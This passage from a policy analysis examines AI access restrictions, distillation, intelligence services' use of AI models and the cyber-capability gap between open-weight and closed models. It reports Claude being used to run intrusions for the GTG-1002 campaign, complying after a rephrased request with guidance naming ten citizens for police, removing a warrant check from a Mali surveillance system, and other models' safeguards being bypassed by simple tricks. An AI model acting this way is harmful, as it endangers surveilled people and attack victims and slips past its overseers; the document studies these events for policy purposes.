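There is some outside evidence that safeguards against distillation can slow a developer. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is weak evidence because it rests on one anonymous account of one delayed model. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or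 four times its size.

Monitoring can harm honest customers. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but the customer still pays for it. The American agencies' advisory goes further and suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web raises the strong objection that a customer under false suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If the bank in Lyon triggered such a system, the bank might install a faulty fix in its payment software, whereas after an open refusal its staff would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

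Providers also warn one another. Anthropic passes technical signs of distillation to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and other firms' observations helped it identify some of the February campaigns. These warnings matter because distillers can switch to another company's model, so one careful company achieves little if its competitors are lax. The advisory accuses DeepSeek of using Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. Competitors have a reason to be lax, since distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on traffic amounting to trillions of tokens.

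Providers usually protect model weights by keeping few copies, encrypting them, and limiting which people and machines can read them. They can also cap how fast data leaves the servers that store the weights. At 100 megabits per second, copying weights the size of Kimi K3's would take two and a half days, which gives security staff time to notice. There is little public evidence of how well these measures work against a determined intelligence service.

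### American policy on distillation

The US government has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, published a memo accusing groups based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The government promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop good practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren found it almost funny that the government had committed to exploring measures without taking any. Collins reports that the State Department then raised the issue with other governments.

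September's advisory was more specific. It described distillation as the core of how the six companies build models, and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

Penalties have not followed. In June the Commerce Department was reportedly ready to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found that by October the administration had not blacklisted any company for distillation or adopted a comprehensive policy on the practice.

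Blacklisting would not close fraudulent accounts, because the people behind them already hide their identities. It might still deter a company with other business to lose. Anthropic has pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba, for example, has shares listed in New York and operations in the United States. A start-up that sells only in China has much less to lose.

In July, Uren doubted that anything short of cutting everyone off would work, because too many people make money from the trade. The October results suggest Uren was too pessimistic about distillation, which needs a huge volume of answers and so leaves a pattern. The doubt still seems justified for resale to individuals, whose few questions a day look like anyone else's.

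### Signs that a restriction is leaking

A provider can look for accounts that behave as one customer. In the February campaigns, hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability, and some of the accounts shared payment methods and timing. If the traffic reappears under new names within days of a ban, the customer still has access. When only a short list of organisations is approved, the provider can also ask each one to confirm who its users are and look for activity that none of them recognises.

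A regulator can't see the traffic, and shouldn't rely entirely on a company that earns money from it for information. It could have testers in an excluded country try to buy the model, then check whether what they receive is genuine. If they can buy real Claude but not real Mythos, excluded users can get around the general restriction, but the approved list is probably keeping them away from Mythos. The regulator could also track prices. A restriction that works should make genuine access scarce and expensive, so steep discounts on the real model suggest that it isn't working.

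The number of banned accounts is a poor measure, because it rises both when detection improves and when fraud increases. It would be better to require providers to report how long they took to cut off each intruder, which was two weeks for the forum members who got into Mythos Preview.

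## What foreign intelligence services have: their own models and other people's

Foreign intelligence services run AI models on their own machines, but companies built most of the models that outsiders know about. Chinese and Russian operators have also kept using American models under cover. This public evidence only partly supports an argument that opponents of restrictions often make, that cutting China's or Russia's services off from Claude or ChatGPT is pointless because they already have comparable models. If a service does have one, a provider could not hold it back even by closing every fraudulent account.

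An intelligence agency can train its own model, have a domestic company supply or adapt one, download an open-weight model, or use a foreign company's AI service, usually while hiding its identity. Agencies seldom disclose what they buy, so a secret programme may exist even where the table shows little public information.

| Source of the model | China | Russia | Israel | United States and Britain |
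|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the service | Patents and proposals, no confirmed frontier model | Little is public | An Arabic model by Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit | Little is public |
| Supplied by a company at home | Many military tenders for DeepSeek and other models | Little is public | Little is public | American agencies use models from Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Open-weight download | Military researchers adapted Meta's Llama | Malware linked to military intelligence used Alibaba's Qwen | Little is public | Little is public |
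| Foreign company's service | Claude, under cover | Claude, under cover | Microsoft's cloud, as an open customer | Little is public for Britain |

### Models made at home

Most of what outsiders know about the Chinese state's use of AI models concerns its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), because the PLA advertises some of its purchases. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. PLA units asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another, in Anhui province, wanted a cyber training range with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

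Other searches had similar results. A Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, and the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens that called for DeepSeek-based tools. A tender shows what a unit wanted, but not whether the product arrived or worked.

McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The Pentagon seems to agree. In its annual report on China's military, it credited the country's commercial and academic sectors with narrowing the gap to American models in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

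Much less is known about the Ministry of State Security. *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), a news-agency story in the Deccan Chronicle, says the ministry set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, that helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. This may be plain industrial policy, but it also suggests that the ministry expects to rely on the companies' models, since a service training its own frontier model would want the chips for itself. A secret programme to train one would compete with DeepSeek and Alibaba for scarce chips.

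The ministry also has little need to own a laboratory, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation to assist intelligence work, as Remler (2026) points out in *Red Lines*. Remler also describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that used a DeepSeek-based system to build psychological profiles and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its clients included Chinese intelligence bodies and PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan.

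An intelligence service can add secret data to a company's model. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources. Such a model could be much better than Claude at one narrow job and much worse at everything else. Haver warns that developers and sellers of these tools have reason to exaggerate, and that it is unclear how well the tools work.

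The best public example of an intelligence service training a model on secret data it collected comes from Israel. In March 2025 The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that Unit 8200 was building a ChatGPT-like tool from intercepted Palestinian conversations in Arabic. The unit also relied on a foreign supplier, Microsoft. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

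American agencies can buy frontier models from American companies. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a system with no connection to the internet. Britain has no comparable supplier. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published results in March 2026 from tests in which commercial models attacked a simulated company network, but these don't show which models GCHQ's analysts use.

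### Downloaded models

With an open-weight model, an intelligence service gets many of the benefits of owning a model without paying to train it. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described adapting a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to analyse public information. Haver notes that the researchers thought existing language models made up too much information to be used directly for such work.

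Russia's clearest known case involves a Chinese model, Qwen. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent requests to a version of Qwen and received commands to run on the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The hackers reached Qwen through Hugging Face, an American site that hosts open-weight models, so the site could trace their requests. They could have avoided this by running the model themselves.

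Some users rely on more than one model. In 2026 Anthropic banned a China-based researcher with links to the Academy of Military Science who had used Claude to write targeting software for suppressing air defences. The software's default scenario listed 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, which the ban did not affect.

### GTG-1002

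The best-known case of spies using a foreign company's model is the September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic disclosed it that November and blamed it on a Chinese state group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool for writing and running software, to carry out the attacks.

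An operator first entered a target, such as a technology company, a bank, a chemical manufacturer or a government agency. The group's own software divided the job into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Scanning a server or checking a password looks like routine security work on its own, which fitted the operators' story that they were testing a client's defences.

In one intrusion, Claude mapped the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and confirmed that the code worked. A person read the findings and approved the attack, and Claude then broke in and explored the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another intrusion, Claude spent two to six hours logging in with stolen passwords, copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A person spent five to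 twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of requests, which reached several operations a second. That figure measures effort, and people still decided whom to attack, when to move from scouting to breaking in, and which stolen passwords to use inside a network.

Claude's false findings included passwords that did not work and supposed discoveries that were already public. Anthropic considers the need to check such results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it does not estimate how much of the time saved was then spent on checking.

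Nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose report names no victims and gives none of the internet addresses or malicious files that would let outsiders check its account. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski stressed that the tools were simple and mostly open source. The way the group coordinated them and the volume of work it got done were new.

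Nobody outside GTG-1002 knows why the group used Claude, an American model, when it could have downloaded a Chinese one. Claude may have been better at long programming tasks, or easier to set up. Remler argues that Chinese operators running online influence campaigns chose American services largely because they were free and convenient. If GTG-1002 had similar reasons, losing access to Claude would probably have delayed its work but not ended it.

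Using Anthropic's model allowed the company to monitor the group. Over ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. If the group had run DeepSeek on its own servers, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

Russian hackers took similar risks in 2026. Anthropic caught a group whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the software for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This method removes much of the time that defenders normally gain by learning to recognise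 an attacker's tools.

### Surveillance with ordinary models

In September 2026 Anthropic described surveillance operations that it had stopped between January and July. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* emphasises that the operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and never the stronger Fable or Mythos models that the June order covered.

In China, a religious-affairs intelligence office used Claude to compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Presbyterians. Each file had a space for recording leverage over the person. According to Anthropic, this work had once taken many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant was now producing thousands of investigations a month.

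A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and wrote a manual on its method for colleagues. The bureau also asked Claude for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Claude refused a police academy student's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After the student rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the police to intercept, summon or watch closely.

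Another operator, whom Anthropic thinks was probably a contractor for Chinese state security, wanted informants close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then had Claude pick out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude drafted approaches in Syrian dialect for the operator, who spoke no Arabic, and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, where Chinese police could pressure the families.

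Two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts to build tools for a shared surveillance system called Arman, which holds each subject's identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit had Claude analyse about 155,000 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser add-on, disguised as a prayer-time guide, that collected the identities of social media users.

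The case in Mali went furthest. A consultant used Claude as the main engineer of Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can write a file on the user of any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes these files. Lakana 360 runs on models inside Mali, so the finished system kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

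Anthropic can describe only the operations it caught. It has high confidence that the Iranian units belonged to the security apparatus, but low confidence that a contractor ran the Syrian operation. Even so, the cases show that a government can greatly expand surveillance without a frontier model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making this work cheaper but having little effect on whom governments target.

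### The NSA loses Mythos

America's National Security Agency had better access to Mythos than almost any foreign service could get, but parts of the agency still lost it in June 2026. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had used the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they lost it too when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. One person told Defense One that the agency might still have access to earlier versions under older arrangements.

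Mythos may have had considerable hacking ability. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. In both accounts the NSA used Mythos against government systems, but only Warner's suggests that it broke into nearly all the classified ones.

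The order meant to keep foreign spies from using Mythos had also cut off the NSA. Lutnick's list of 26 June included federal agencies, which may have restored the NSA's access. The episode suggests but doesn't prove that the NSA had no equally good model of its own for this work.

### Which controls can reach a spy

Restricting access to a closed model affects only the intelligence services that use it covertly, and their loss may be temporary. Klein said some users Anthropic had blocked later moved to open-source models. The export rule on military-intelligence users also provides no way to identify a unit that hides behind a contractor or a student's account.

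Controls on chips and rented computing affect the PLA indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models it adapts. McFaul and Bresnick make this argument, and it is a good one as long as the PLA depends on DeepSeek and Alibaba. Defences against distillation also help, because what a Chinese company learns from Claude's answers may later reach its military customers.

These controls do much less to stop a service from running a model that already exists. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Sixteen H100s provide about 2 per cent of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on rentals begins to apply. Smugglers can easily move that many chips, and both models are public.

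How much a service loses without the best model also depends on what it wants to do. To watch dissidents, it needs access to phone networks, police files and people who know whom to look for, and a government already has these or can compel others to provide them. An ordinary model can do the remaining work and even replace some of the staff, as the operator who spoke no Arabic found. Withholding only the best model therefore does little to protect the people under surveillance.

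A stronger model is a real advantage for breaking into a well-defended bank, because the attacker may need a flaw that nobody has found before. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, seems to take this seriously. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber abilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China, and he may have wanted to justify a larger budget. But the warning would be odd if he believed his own service already had something as good.

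The case for withholding a model from intelligence services is therefore strongest for the few models that are unusually good at finding new flaws. With weaker models, a government has more to lose from a complete cut-off, because the provider can no longer see the methods of services that move to their own servers. Letting them stay also has risks. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied across many sessions before Anthropic stepped in, and in Mali the surveillance system was already running.

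## Estimating what rivals can do without access, and how much time a restriction buys

Withholding a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws helps only until a rival has one as good. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general ability. Most estimates of the gap in cyberattack ability are between four and eight months.

Nearly all these measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones. This comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the United States and China, because the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. It is a better guide to what criminals and smaller states can do, since they must wait for someone to publish the weights. A Chinese developer and any agency it supplies can use a model before its weights are published.

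### Counting the days

To measure how far a rival is behind, testers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then look up when a leading model first reached the rival's current score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

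The estimated lag depends on which dates the tester picks. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a lag of 52 days, and released the weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days. By Raschka's December count, the lag was 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release. The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. If no other open-weight model overtook it, the lag had grown to more than 180 days by early November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. An estimate of the lag made the week after a big release can therefore be a third of one made the week before.

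The length of time a particular closed model stayed ahead is more useful for judging a restriction. Raschka's scores put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, above Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so an open-weight model had passed it in general ability within 148 days.

When the leaders speed up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in what its models can do. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its launch, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. By 4 December Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The closed models had improved quickly in those six weeks.

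### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the group's own estimates. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at around three months, and in May 2026 at four. On a visual reasoning test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the gap was about seven months.

Epoch AI also has an index for cyber ability. In October 2026, Barry used it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to assess GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, made by the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This estimate covers only one model at one date. A single score also hides differences between skills, which matter because an attacker may need only one of them.

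In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up.

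It treats the long attacks as a less reliable measure of the gap because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall on a long attack because it can't keep to a plan for hours, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag depends on the test. UK AISI found it five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on the long ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put it about eight months behind in general ability, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

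Lyptus Research instead compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. The Decoder reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months on this measure. The task length the best models could manage was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. But the results depended heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

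Open models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months when the questions are public and 8 to 10 months when they are private. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months for the whole history of open models.

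| Source | Model and ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models in early 2026, general | 4 on average |
| dig.watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general, as CAISI measured it | 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| The Decoder | Open models, cyber, by length of task | 5.7 |

The cyber figures do not apply to biology, where the published tests mostly measure whether a model refuses dangerous questions. Someone who wants to restrict a model because of pathogen risks has no comparable estimate of the gap.

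### The Kimi K3 tests

In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with its strongest American rivals on a small set of cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot announced the model and a few days before its weights were due for release.

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The tester gives the model a flawed copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across the tasks, ranging from crashing the program to taking it over by running any code the attacker likes.

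The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and crosses about 20 machines. The testers gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
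| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The average of 76 per cent comes from The Decoder. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, scored 24 per cent and got to step 11 on average. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leaders.

The most important result for a defender is that Kimi K3 never turned a known flaw into a working attack on the browser, though it often got partway. But it did complete one network attack, which shows that it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended company by itself.

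Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt trials. If the rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so money would not stop anyone from repeating it. On a real network, though, failed attempts may set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alerts, and the testers had deliberately built in a route through it.

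The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, while Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal in July might therefore have got more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model. The testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, because they couldn't run all their usual tests on it.

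### GLM-5.3 and after

Three weeks later Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.AI's own results. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, against 83.8 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, more than double its predecessor's result.

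Z.AI pooled three sets of results for each ExploitBench task, so its score of 54.4 per cent may not be comparable with government scores. It is still close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April.

Outside testers broadly confirmed the jump. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a Chinese rival look reckless, but Japan's AI safety institute also found the new model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

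The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it still trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind.

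Anthropic's comparison implies a much shorter gap. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months later. Anthropic had expected other developers to need 6 to 12 months. Both figures can be right, because carrying an attack through a whole network takes more skills than building one from a flaw.

GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on real software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model used these to build web pages that could steal a file from anyone who visited them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, including set-up and early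 trials. Similar attempts against Chrome cost about as much and failed.

Moonshot's own early figures suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this work. If so, the cyber gap by November was probably shorter than estimates based on GLM-5.3 indicate.

### Hidden models and flattering scores

Outsiders can measure only the models that developers let them use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached any given score earlier in private. Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public could use Fable 5, so a comparison limited to public models dates Anthropic's progress too late. The Chinese developer Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, and must have finished it some time before the announcement.

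Hidden American models make the true lead longer than it looks, and hidden Chinese models make it shorter. These errors don't simply cancel for a government considering a restriction, because it knows about the model it wants to withhold but may not know that a laboratory in Beijing already has an equally capable one. If so, the restriction denies that laboratory, and any agency it supplies, very little from the start.

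Test scores can also overstate a model's ability, and distillation is one possible reason. A developer that trains on Claude's answers will mostly collect answers to common kinds of questions, which are also the kinds that public tests contain. Its model may then do well on the tests but badly on unfamiliar work. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits.

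CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had rated its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

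Other causes could produce the same pattern. Scores on the public mathematics tests were nearly all above 95 per cent, too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. Developers may also train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. And GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score more than doubled after Z.AI trained it on cyber tasks, so Kimi K3 may have lacked that training.

Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own designs. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro confirms this, because it improved after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. That is a fair point, though Moonshot could have collected answers from Anthropic's models before then.

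Irregular found another way that test scores can overstate GLM-5.3's ability. When the model looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, its memory of the original code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. Memory also raises closed models' scores, so it may not change the gap between them and GLM-5.3 much.

At least one bias makes open-weight models look worse than they are. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it did not tune them for its tests, whereas a determined attacker would do that tuning.

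### Foreign availability

Officials who write export controls have to consider foreign availability, which is whether the target can get a comparable item from another source. If it can, the control mostly moves sales to another supplier.

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so its supply is limited only by the chips needed to run it, whereas with machine tools officials have to ask how many units the other supplier can make. Price is rarely an obstacle. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

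Whether the other model is comparable depends on the job. The bank in Lyon could have switched to an open-weight model for summarising contracts at any time in 2026. Kimi K3 was not comparable in July for building full attacks on Chrome. By September GLM-5.3 may have been comparable for some attacks, since Anthropic's own researchers compared it with Mythos Preview.

A government therefore has to specify which ability it wants to withhold before it can judge whether that ability is already available abroad. If China's Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws that set off the June order, as Anthropic reported, rivals already had that ability and the order did not delay them. The order could still have delayed their access to the restricted model's stronger abilities, which the reported bypass might also have exposed.

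### How much time a restriction buys

As a rough illustration, suppose defenders get a model on the day it is finished and rivals match it 6.5 months later, the middle of Epoch AI's cyber estimate. Defenders then have a 198-day head start. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June, which cut off defenders as well as everyone else, would use up 9 per cent of it. If rivals need only three months, the head start is 91 days and the same shutdown would use up 20 per cent.

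If a control on chips or distillation slowed rivals so that they needed 8 months instead of 6.5, defenders would get 243 days, a gain of about 45 days or 23 per cent. That would make up for two shutdowns like the one in June, with nine days left over.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. If that takes 60 days, a number chosen for illustration, a flaw found in the last 60 days of the head start will still be unpatched when rivals catch up.

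| | Rivals match in 3 months | In 6.5 months | In 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 91 days | 198 days | 243 days |
| Share used up by an 18-day shutdown | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Days in which finding a flaw still helps, if repair takes 60 days | 31 | 138 | 183 |
| Share of those days used up by an 18-day shutdown | 58% | 13% | 10% |

Repair time matters most when the head start is short. If the head start is three months, a shutdown early in that period would use up more than half of the useful days. The June shutdown began three days after the models came out, but defenders could still use Anthropic's older models.

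The sums also leave out any harm the control does to defenders beyond the shutdown. If a control lengthens the head start from 6.5 to 8 months but excludes people who would have done more than about 19 per cent of the repairs, fewer flaws get fixed in total. A short list of approved users could easily have that effect on software that only its owner can examine.

The least certain assumption is that the control slows rivals at all. Nobody has measured how many months the chip controls have added, and the gap on UK AISI's tests narrowed while they were in force. An order that switches a model off for everyone can hardly widen the gap by more than its own length. Even a rival that depended completely on the model's answers would lose only about 18 days in an 18-day shutdown, and the defenders would lose the same 18 days. At best, then, the June order delayed rivals as much as it delayed defenders,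 so it can be justified only by Anthropic's repair of the safeguards in the meantime.

### Is a short gap worth having?

In June 2026, just after the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. On this view, a government that holds back a model for a few months annoys its allies and handicaps its own defenders, and attackers get the ability anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without such a model.

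Uren was early, because the best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, and both it and Kimi K3 were far behind the leaders in the July tests. But GLM-5.3 arrived within about two months, so Uren was right about the trend.

The opposing view is that a few months are enough to fix the most important software. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Once someone fixes a flaw that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview, attackers can't use GLM-5.3 to exploit it on an updated machine.

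This works well for a browser, whose maker can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days. Even then, the fix has to reach users quickly once its code is public, because GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a Firefox fix into an attack. It works much less well for a power company or a bank that tests every update for months, because the whole gap may pass before the first fix is in place.

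If the aim is to keep a strategic lead over China, the US government can renew a lead of a few months by withholding each new model for a while, though the lead never becomes permanent. Each delay loses customers and angers allies, and the lead lasts only as long as American developers keep improving as fast as Chinese ones.

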